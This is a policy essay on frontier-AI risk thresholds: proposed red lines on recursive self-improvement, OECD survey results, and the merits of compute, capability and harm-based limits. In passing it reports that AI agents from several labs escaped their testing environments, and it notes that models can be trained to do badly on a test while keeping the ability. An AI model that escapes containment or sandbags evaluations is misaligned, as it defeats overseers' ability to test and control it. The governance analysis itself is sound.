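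The AI Safety Connect statement proposes that governments start from the limits companies have set for themselves and turn them into one common threshold that outsiders verify. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. This matters because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases, which checks before public release would miss. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would also prepare for international emergencies, with ways to shut systems down.

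The phrase "until it can be done safely" makes this a conditional limit rather than a strict red line. The IDAIS scientists had moved toward similar limits in London that April.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, had earlier responded to a complaint that the Call's examples left out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the campaign also wanted to stop its precursors, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

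By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already asked companies to limit AI self-improvement. He had also called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) supported Türk's request and urged countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

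Someone would still have to define the limit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, a problem the London participants had also run into. Governments could avoid inventing a definition by borrowing the companies' own limits, but these differ, so governments would have to choose among them, and adopting the most lenient would change very little.

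### The deadline in December 2026

Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not agreed on red lines, and there is no sign that they have begun to negotiate them. The closest they have come is a September appeal in which a group of leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of Finland. The appeal does not prohibit anything, and no American or Chinese leader was among its original signatories.

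Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework finished on time would still come almost a year after the Call's deadline. EU ministers have since proposed a global agreement to control how AI develops, prompted by warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026).

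The last event on the London workshop's calendar is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. A group of countries could still announce negotiations there. That would follow the organisers' suggested route but would not satisfy the Call itself. An announcement is unlikely with the United States as host. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

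### Can a treaty work without the major powers?

Critics can therefore object that the campaign calls for a long list of loosely defined bans that inspectors would struggle to check, in a treaty that the most important countries may not join. Many of the London participants shared these worries. They thought red lines without technical verification might be purely symbolic, and that any universal red line on loss of control would need the United States and China to coordinate.

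The campaign replies that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. It points out that states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Segerie argued that the United States' rejection of "centralized global governance" did not mean it rejected all international norms. He cited Trump's 2025 promise of an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

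These precedents show that rivals can agree on a text, but making an agreement work is harder. The UNESCO recommendation is not binding. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for the campaign, because its inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But a model's weights are harder to track than bulky chemical stockpiles, because a thief can copy the weights onto a few disks.

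The campaign also cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. A country that gives up landmines reduces the danger from its own mines even if no other country joins, but a country with no frontier developer has no self-improving AI to give up. A coalition of such countries could still bar products from companies that break the rules. This might work if its market were large enough, though participants in London warned that companies might stay out.

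Biological weapons look like the most promising place to start. A treaty already bans them, the IDAIS scientists and the London participants both proposed a red line against AI help in making them, and Trump has said he wants the ban better enforced.

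## The case against relying on thresholds

Some experts, including a few respondents to the OECD survey, doubt that thresholds are a suitable tool for governing frontier AI, whether a company or a treaty sets them. According to Schuett and colleagues, these respondents were worried about method, because nobody can enforce a limit without measuring what it limits.

### Limits without reliable measurements

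To apply a limit on the risk of a mass-casualty attack, a developer would have to guess how many people might attempt one with its model's help, with no record of similar attacks to learn from. Two careful teams could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and neither could show that the other was wrong. As one participant in the OECD consultation wrote, "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

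A capability threshold requires a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to harm, though it doesn't require a probability. Survey respondents agreed that experts lack shared threat models for many risks, and that this makes capability thresholds hard to set (M = 1.06). Compute thresholds are easier to measure, but they are no easier to justify. Schuett and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's criticism that existing compute thresholds lack evidence-based reasons.

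Industry lobbying probably does not explain these doubts. Private-sector respondents were less worried than others that the limits of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.667 against 1.455), although the private-sector group was small. *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are.

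Some researchers have tried to supply the missing numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes experts' probability estimates for harms of different severity. A regulator could use these, but the estimates reflect expert judgment rather than how often such harms have occurred. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could produce decent estimates of the damage from a particular attack, but a risk threshold also needs the probability that someone attempts it, which would still be largely guesswork.

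### When the measure becomes the target

The survey's respondents also worried about Goodhart's law, of which Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example. American regulators limited cars' nitrogen oxide emissions and used a standard laboratory test to check compliance. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The cars passed for years, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

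An AI developer could make a measure unreliable without being dishonest. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for models that score 60% or more on a biology test, and a developer trains ten versions of a model whose true ability is slightly above that level. Each version has a one-in-four chance of scoring below 60% by luck, so the developer has about a 94% chance of getting at least one that does. It could release that version without the extra safeguards, even though it is as dangerous as the other nine.

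Participants in the consultation applied Goodhart's law mainly to compute thresholds, because a single number is easy to game. One wrote that "the ease of gameability" raised critical questions about whether they were suitable. But only four participants strongly opposed compute thresholds, while 26 wanted to combine them with other types. A combination is harder to game because a developer would have to get under several limits at once.

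The Volkswagen case supports this remedy. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust fumes on the road, a second test that the software was not designed for. European regulators have since added road tests and kept the emission limits.

### The same model in different places

A threshold for models doesn't account for where people use them. A mediocre model is harmless when it helps a pupil with homework, but it could do serious damage if a water company lets it run the pumps. A regulator who examined only the most capable models would miss the water company's use of this one.

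Fourteen participants in the consultation wanted thresholds to account for the setting in which people use a system or how many people it reaches. One suggested sorting systems by intended use, so that each field could have its own rules. Another said that interactions between several AI agents may lead to behaviour that is hard to predict from training each one in isolation. A few survey respondents objected that the questionnaire seemed to assume that more capable AI is always riskier.

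The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, made a related argument to the EU while the OECD's consultation was still open. CIPL (2024) asked for a non-prescriptive code of practice in which a developer's duties would depend on the context and risk of its model, as assessed by the developer. Context matters, but a developer that assesses it for its own model has the same conflict of interest as one that sets its own threshold.

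This objection is stronger against thresholds for models than against thresholds in general. The 14 participants proposed another kind of threshold, such as extra checks on any system with more than a million users. Survey respondents also supported the idea (0.94). Such thresholds can't fully replace tests of the model, though, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance all the ways people will use it, and may never find out once the weights are public.

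### The cost of a badly placed line

Any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. One consultation participant warned that a compute limit set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny each year, while one set too high would become "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk". Setting the limit too low delays useful products, and the paperwork would be harder for a small firm with no compliance staff than for Google.

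Industry's published objections are fairly mild. *Comments of ACT* is a short letter to the OECD from ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies. The association supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urges the OECD to follow its own policy principles. It also recommends the association's framework for healthcare AI, which shares responsibility among those who develop, distribute, deploy and use a system. That framework is hard to reconcile with a threshold that puts every duty on the model's developer, but the association does not draw this conclusion or oppose thresholds in the letter.

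The burden on small firms is also the easiest of these problems to reduce. Another consultation participant argued that training compute indicates how much a developer can spend, so a compute threshold can cover rich companies and spare small ones. A small firm could still suffer if a threshold delayed a large model that its product relied on. The delay would also affect people who want the model for good purposes, including security teams looking for flaws in their own software.

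### Planning for harm that nobody can predict

Critics of thresholds also need an alternative. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) offers one, the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The post, which does not represent the OECD's official views, appeared on the OECD.AI website on 4 December, after AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments.

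The argument starts from the difference between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921. People face risk when they can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both. A casino faces risk, since it knows the odds of every bet. A government faces uncertainty if it knows that AI can help with some cyberattacks, but not how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

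Governments can either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Developers also know more about their systems than governments do. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé.

They propose making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm, and keeping the capacity to adapt. For example, a hospital worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could replace its outdated software. It could also separate the network that runs its ventilators from the one that carries its email, to stop an attack from spreading, and avoid long contracts with one AI supplier so that it can adapt. The hospital doesn't need to know the probability of an attack to do any of this, and the first two measures would also protect it from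 attackers who don't use AI.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) likewise argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that discussions of AI risk need a clear analysis of uncertainty. They start from an approach that divides risk into several components. Disaster planners commonly use three: the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. Thresholds for AI models mostly limit the hazard, while resilience mostly reduces vulnerability.

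Before any of the summits had taken place, CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) also urged UK policymakers to build resilience. Three years later, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026). According to Stan's (2026) summary, he believes testing is not enough. This position is notable because his government runs one of the leading AI testing institutes, but it is an argument for adding defences, not for giving up tests.

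### Four futures and one fixed number

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 give another reason to distrust fixed numbers. Hobbs and colleagues write that if progress stalls, AI systems will do a range of tasks that take a person hours. If it slows, they will manage well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, they will do many professional tasks on a computer that take about a month, and if it accelerates, they will match or surpass people in cognitive tasks. The experts the OECD consulted had little confidence that they could predict which of these would happen.

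Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out any of the four scenarios using evidence up to October 2025. AI has since advanced too far for a plateau at its 2025 level to be plausible, but the remaining scenarios still span a very wide range.

A threshold that looks sensible when a regulator chooses it could soon be useless if AI progress slows or accelerates. Suppose a regulator requires a safety case for any model that can do a month's work unaided. If progress slows, perhaps no model will reach this threshold by 2030. If it accelerates, every leading model could pass it well before then, and the regulator would need a higher threshold to tell them apart.

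Yet the same scenarios support thresholds. A threshold's duties apply only once a model reaches it, so a government can adopt one without knowing whether that will happen in 2027 or 2035. If no model reaches it, the rule imposes very little burden. A law that imposes the same duties from a fixed date, by contrast, depends on a guess about the pace of progress. Uncertainty about timing is therefore a reason to revise thresholds often rather than do without them.

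### Why resilience also needs trigger points

The town below the dam could move its hospital uphill, which would help however high the river rose. But the council would still need an alert level to decide when to send the crew to raise the barriers. Resilience to AI doesn't remove the need for thresholds either. A bank can prepare to disconnect a faulty AI system, but someone has to decide in advance what would justify disconnecting it.

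Mila's own work on finance describes organisations whose safeguards "automatically trigger human intervention when specific risk thresholds are exceeded". In the French edition of the report, Mila places guardrails and "ecosystem resilience" in a single framework. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé also leave room for thresholds, since they advise governments not to focus "solely" on predicting probabilities and impacts.

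A bank's trigger points are much easier to set than a threshold for frontier AI. The bank knows from millions of past payments what normal activity looks like, so it can tell when an AI system starts to behave oddly. But the trigger works only after something has begun to go wrong. This may be acceptable for a fraudulent payment, which the bank can often reverse. For an engineered pandemic, the first clear signal could be people falling ill. Vaccines and protective equipment would save far fewer lives at that point than preventing the pathogen's release.

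Resilience also changes who pays. A threshold puts most of the cost on the few companies that build the most capable models, whereas resilience requires spending by every hospital, bank and water company that an attacker might target, including those in poor countries that have no say in how AI is developed.

Supporters of thresholds can accept much of the sceptics' criticism of measurement, as Koessler and colleagues did when they advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Respondents to the OECD survey strongly agreed that a developer should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), the third-highest score in the survey. A rough estimate may be good enough for deciding when to look further, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

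Respondents also agreed that, between the levels of acceptable and unacceptable risk, companies should keep reducing risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Safety engineers call this principle "as low as reasonably practicable". It addresses the worry that developers will stop caring about safety once they are below the upper limit, because even well below it they still have a reason to fix problems that are inexpensive to fix.

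The organisers of the Paris session defended thresholds more generally, writing that they "impose order on the messy continuum of reality". No exact water level separates a high river from a flood, but the authorities still have to choose one. AI developers face the same choice even without a threshold, because releasing a model means treating its risk as acceptable. A threshold makes the developer commit to a limit before it has a finished product and a launch date.

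The two approaches can also work together. The IDAIS scientists in London proposed delaying the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities while defenders fix the weaknesses these models find. The threshold gives defenders time, and their resilience determines how much they need. A short delay may be enough if hospitals can install a security fix within two days. If they take six months, the developer would have to hold the model back much longer, or the regulator would have to set a lower threshold so the work could start earlier.

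## What to measure: training compute, capability or estimated harm

The main measures on which a threshold can be based are training compute, a model's capabilities, and an estimate of the harm it could cause. The closer a measure is to actual harm, the harder it is to take. The last column of the table gives the average support among the OECD's respondents for each kind of threshold, as Schuett and colleagues report it.

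| Measure | When a developer can know it | What an outsider needs to check it | Relation to harm | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Records of chip use, for example from a cloud company | Very indirect | 0.28 |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Access to the model and people able to test it | Indirect | 1.13 |
| Estimated harm | After testing, with information about attackers and defences | All of the above, plus the reasoning behind the estimate | Direct | 1.07 |

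### Training compute and the legal lines

The numbers in laws on training compute are hard to picture. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A developer would therefore need roughly 53,000 of these chips to perform 10²⁵ operations in a week. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $7 million for a run of that size and $70 million for one ten times larger.

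Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the category. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in its amended form in March 2026, both set a higher threshold, defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

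In the EU, a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The same model falls below the compute threshold in California and New York. However, California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total, so if the company used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, it would have a frontier model under Californian law. Both states also have a revenue test of $500 million a year, so a smaller company with an equally large model would have fewer duties.

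Neither threshold marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. The EU threshold covered a handful of existing models when the law was new, while the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US executive order was meant for models that did not yet exist.

### The dispute over compute

Heim and Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can't easily cut compute without making the model worse. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to tighten security around the run. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. A compute threshold also mostly spares small developers.

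Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is a poor guide to risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve testing, and would base a model's safeguards on the test results. Regulators in other fields already use crude filters this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create.

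In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that even this relies too much on compute. She objects that governments have not justified their thresholds, and points out that small models are improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and training methods, which a count of operations does not measure.

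She also shows that it can be unclear which operations to count. Some models consist of several specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any given question, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to count the training of every part. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the total. One biology model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors.

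*The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, identifies her as the head of the company's research lab, and Aya is a Cohere model. Cohere competes with larger developers by building smaller, more efficient models, so it has an interest in the argument that size matters less than people think. However, the leaderboard scores are public, so anyone can check them.

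Much of the disagreement is about how fast compute will become less useful as a guide. Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual. They accepted that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but doubted that they would let it skip several generations. They advised regulators to count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning, and California's approach of counting it looks wiser.

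Compute spent after training is a harder problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a compute line might match models above it if its users let it work on each problem for much longer. A regulator could try to count this compute too, but the total would then depend on the user, so the same model could be below the line for a student and above it for a criminal gang with a large budget. Older models may not be able to make good use of so much extra compute, which would limit how far they could catch up.

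Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this could produce a model of similar ability that stays below a regulatory compute threshold. Compute thresholds are therefore better at catching a dangerous ability when it first appears than at controlling its spread. The first model able to plan a serious cyberattack will probably be one of the largest at the time, so a threshold would flag it for testing. Two years later, a much smaller model may have the same ability but fall below the threshold.

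A regulator could lower the compute threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep covering equally capable models. But even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, Rijo reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold would add still more, many of them from start-ups and universities.

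Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically because it is set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But it would always select the same share of models, whether nearly all of them were harmless or half were dangerous. Developers could also shift the threshold by releasing dozens of trivial models. Heim and Koessler mention a version that is harder to manipulate, with the threshold set a factor of ten below the largest model at the time.

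How much these flaws matter depends on which rules apply to models above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where including a harmless model by mistake only creates some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would be much more serious if models above the threshold were banned.

The OECD's respondents similarly agreed that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), and agreed less strongly that it could help select systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Companies leaned towards disagreeing with the second statement (-0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). Overall support was lower for the general statement that some thresholds should be based on compute (0.28), so respondents evidently favored compute more when its role was limited.

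In the public consultation, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said that compute thresholds soon become outdated. But 19 valued the chance to assess a system before development and deployment. Only three thought compute was sufficient on its own, while 26 wanted to combine it with other measures.

These counts are not independent of the published debate, because Heim and Hooker both took part in the consultation. Schuett and colleagues quote one comment that calls compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an "even cruder" one for harm, which matches a sentence in Heim and Koessler's paper almost word for word. The warning that a badly placed limit becomes "decorative" closely follows Hooker's essay.

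One proposed fix is "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better training methods. A developer might say that its new model performs as if it had been trained with GPT-4's methods and four times GPT-4's compute. Companies can use this measure to decide when to test a model during training. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because the result depends on which performance test the developer chooses. A regulator relying on such a test would in effect be measuring capability.

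### Capability: from a threat model to a safeguard

Nineteen consultation participants favoured capability thresholds, the most for any alternative to compute. To set one, a developer starts with a threat model and looks for the point in the attack or accident where an AI system would make the difference.

Take a gang that wants to steal from a bank. It has to trick an employee into opening a malicious file, move from that computer to the payment system, send the money out without setting off an alarm, and launder it. Suppose that many gangs can manage the first step and the last, but very few can reach the payment system. A developer could then work as follows:

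1. It identifies the step where most attackers fail, which here is the move to the payment system.
2. It describes the ability that would remove this obstacle, such as getting from an ordinary office computer to a payment system without expert help.
3. It builds a test, perhaps a copy of a bank's network, and chooses a level, such as success in one attempt out of ten.
4. It decides which safeguards a model at that level needs. These might include checks on who can use the model for security work, monitoring for signs of an attack, and stronger protection of the weights.
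5. It tests new models against the level and applies the safeguards when one reaches it.

If the developer gets the threat model wrong, the later steps are wasted. A model that writes perfect scam emails would add little danger if gangs already write good ones. If the main obstacle to theft were laundering the money, a model that could break into payment systems would not make many more thefts succeed. A single test score can't show how much harm a capability would add, so the developer needs the threat model to judge that.

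Survey respondents agreed that threat models should inform capability thresholds (1.05). They were less enthusiastic about human uplift studies (0.61), in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. This preference is a little surprising, because an uplift study measures an effect that researchers can only assume when they build a threat model. Respondents may have been thinking of the expense of uplift studies, or the difficulty of recruiting people who resemble real attackers. The two methods work best together, because researchers can use a threat model to decide which step of an attack an uplift study should examine.

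Respondents agreed more strongly that capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21). But they also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13).

Companies use different labels and levels in their own systems. According to Rijo, Anthropic loosely bases its safety levels on those of biological laboratories, while OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as "High" in biology.

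Koessler and colleagues find that companies setting such levels in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, and paid too little attention to how likely this was. A threshold based on possibility alone may be too strict, because few people may want to carry out an attack or society may have good defences. A company might also set biology and cyber thresholds that both sound serious, and unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other.

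Heim and Koessler add that testing capabilities takes a lot of work and can't begin until there is a model to test. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, whereas training compute is much harder to manipulate. These are good reasons to use compute as an easy first filter, and they also mean that the reliability of a capability threshold depends on the quality of the tests.

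### Estimated harm: two ways to use a limit

A risk threshold deals with the unevenness problem by expressing every danger in the same units, such as expected deaths per year. Thirteen consultation participants discussed risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways to use them.

When a company uses the limit directly, as is common in other industries, it estimates the risk of a particular decision, such as releasing a model, and checks whether that risk is within the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. A company or regulator can also use the limit indirectly, to set capability thresholds. It works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Developers then only have to test capabilities. In the bank example, the developer would set the threshold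 at one success in ten attempts, rather than one in two, because it estimates that expected losses would pass the limit at that rate.

In an invented example of the direct use, a regulator decides that a model may add no more than a 0.1% chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. A developer estimates that its new model would add 0.2% if released without safeguards, which is twice the limit. It then adds filters and user checks that it expects to remove 60% of this risk. The remaining risk is 40% of 0.2%, or 0.08%, so the developer may release the model.

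If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would be good accuracy for an event that has never happened, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.008% to 0.8%. The model could be more than ten times safer than it needs to be or eight times too dangerous, and the calculation can't show which. If the developer had estimated 0.12% instead of 0.08%, a strict rule would have blocked the release, even though the evidence would have been almost the same.

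The OECD's respondents seem to have recognised this problem. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but were neutral on whether crossing one should trigger a strict decision rule, such as a ban on release (0.00). Koessler and colleagues also recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to test the model in more depth, but other evidence would also count in the final decision.

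Some parts of the estimate are also more reliable than others. If the developer has misjudged how many people would attempt an attack, both the 0.2% and the 0.08% are wrong by the same factor, and the safeguards still remove 60% of the risk. Testers can check the 60% figure by trying to get past the filters. An estimate that can't be used to judge whether a model is safe may therefore still help a developer choose between two sets of safeguards.

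A strict rule would also tempt developers to produce low estimates. One remedy in the paper is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single person controls the total estimate. Developers also know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on terrorists and criminals, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

Using risk estimates indirectly, to set capability thresholds, avoids some of these problems, since experts can argue over the estimates once, without a launch date approaching. Survey support for this was still lukewarm (0.56). A similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, scored 0.54. Private-sector respondents averaged -0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Errors can also last longer, because a bad estimate built into a capability threshold affects every model tested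 against it until someone revises the threshold.

### Reducing risk below the limit

Many industries use two risk limits, between which companies must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

In the invented example, the regulator could add a lower limit of 0.001%. The model's 0.08% risk would then lie between the limits, so the developer would have to consider further safeguards. If another filter halved that risk, it would remove a 0.04% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, or 0.4 expected deaths per year. If the regulator valued each life at $10 million, the benefit would be $4 million a year.

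A filter that cost $300,000 a year would be worth having even if the risk estimate were ten times too high. One that cost $30 million might look grossly disproportionate, but would be good value if the estimate were ten times too low. The rule is therefore useful for cheap safeguards, which don't require an accurate estimate, but open to dispute for expensive ones. Critics in other industries have called it vague and said it stifles innovation.

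### How other industries justify their limits

Regulators have mostly set risk limits in one of three ways. Some look at the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving. Others compare the technology with an alternative, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. A few, mainly maritime regulators, weigh costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit to society per death it causes, using airline revenues to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

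Most regulators seem to have copied one another. Many set the same limit on the risk to an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Such wide use makes the number familiar, which is a weak justification for it.

Industries agree much less about the acceptable risk of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The first figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, under which a chance of one in 10,000 is unacceptable. The second comes from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

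The invented limit of 0.1%, or one in 1,000, is therefore ten times higher than a level that British regulators call unacceptable. To meet even the most lenient acceptable limit, one in a million, the developer's safeguards would have to stop 99.95% of the added risk instead of 60%. Nobody could demonstrate that with estimates that may be off by a factor of ten. A government that adopted another industry's limits for AI would have to either block many models or accept weaker evidence than nuclear inspectors require.

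Nuclear regulators can set strict numerical limits partly because they understand reactors well. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports that US operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. A US operator can add up the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, many of which have decades of records. AI developers have no comparable list of components with known failure rates. British nuclear regulators rely less on numbers and more on a reasoned case from each operator, which may be the better model for AI.

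Food regulators also set numerical limits, such as the pesticide residue allowed in a product. These resemble capability thresholds more than risk thresholds. An inspector measures the residue and doesn't have to estimate how many people will fall ill, because scientists already did that when setting the limit. This uses a risk threshold indirectly, which works because researchers can study how a chemical affects the body at different doses. For AI, uplift studies are the nearest equivalent.

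The OECD's respondents showed no clear preference among the possible justifications. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Respondents were neutral on using the risks that people accept in everyday life (-0.02). They also agreed that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82). The maritime method would be hard to apply to AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery made with a model may never appear in its developer's revenue.

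Copying a risk limit also means copying decisions about what it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. If an AI regulator allowed a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the total could reach 0.3%. If ten developers each released a model with that much risk, the total could approach 3%, assuming the risks add up. A yearly limit might also fail to cover a weapon that takes three years to build.

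### Could the OECD's own indicators give warning?

The OECD bases its scenarios for 2030 on its AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales it published in a trial version in 2025. They cover nine human abilities: language, problem solving, creativity, social skills, learning and memory, metacognition (reflecting critically on one's own thinking), vision, physical manipulation and robotics.

More than 50 experts helped develop the indicators over five years. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved and level 5 is full human ability. The OECD fixed its ratings in November 2024, placing AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. It used formal tests where they existed and expert judgement for abilities that lack good tests, such as creativity and social interaction.

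The OECD designed the indicators to help governments understand what AI means for jobs and schools. An education ministry could use them to ask which skills pupils will still need, and a labour ministry could use them to see which occupations AI might change. The OECD suggests they can also help clarify which levels of performance raise ethical or safety concerns, but it leaves others to decide how to respond.

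For early warning, the biggest problem is that AI reaches a level only when its performance there is "robust and reliable". This makes sense for employment, because a company won't replace an accountant with a system that gets the books right one time in five. But an attacker might find that success rate good enough for breaking into networks, because they can try another network each time the system fails. The indicators would therefore probably register a dangerous ability well after it had become useful to criminals.

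The scales also stop at human ability, although the OECD says future versions may go further. For now, a system that does what people do but much faster gets no higher rating. A model that finds a thousand software flaws a week could have the same rating as one that finds a single flaw a week, although the faster model would be far more dangerous if misused.

The ratings are too broad to track particular dangers. They also describe the best AI systems in general, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether a company may release a particular model.

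The indicators could still be useful for slower decisions. For example, a government might agree to review its capability thresholds whenever AI moves up a level in problem solving or metacognition, since a general advance would make old tests and threat models less reliable. For the town below the dam, this would be like a seasonal forecast of heavy rain, which is a good reason to inspect the flood barriers but is too imprecise for deciding when to raise them.

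The OECD's plans for the indicators come closer to early warning than the ratings do. It intended to begin regular updates in early 2026, survey an expert panel every month about AI's abilities, and study research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs. A panel could notice researchers starting work on a previously hopeless problem long before any system solved it reliably. To make this useful for safety, the OECD would need to add questions about specific dangers and about what AI can do occasionally as well as every time.

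## Whether indicators give warning in time

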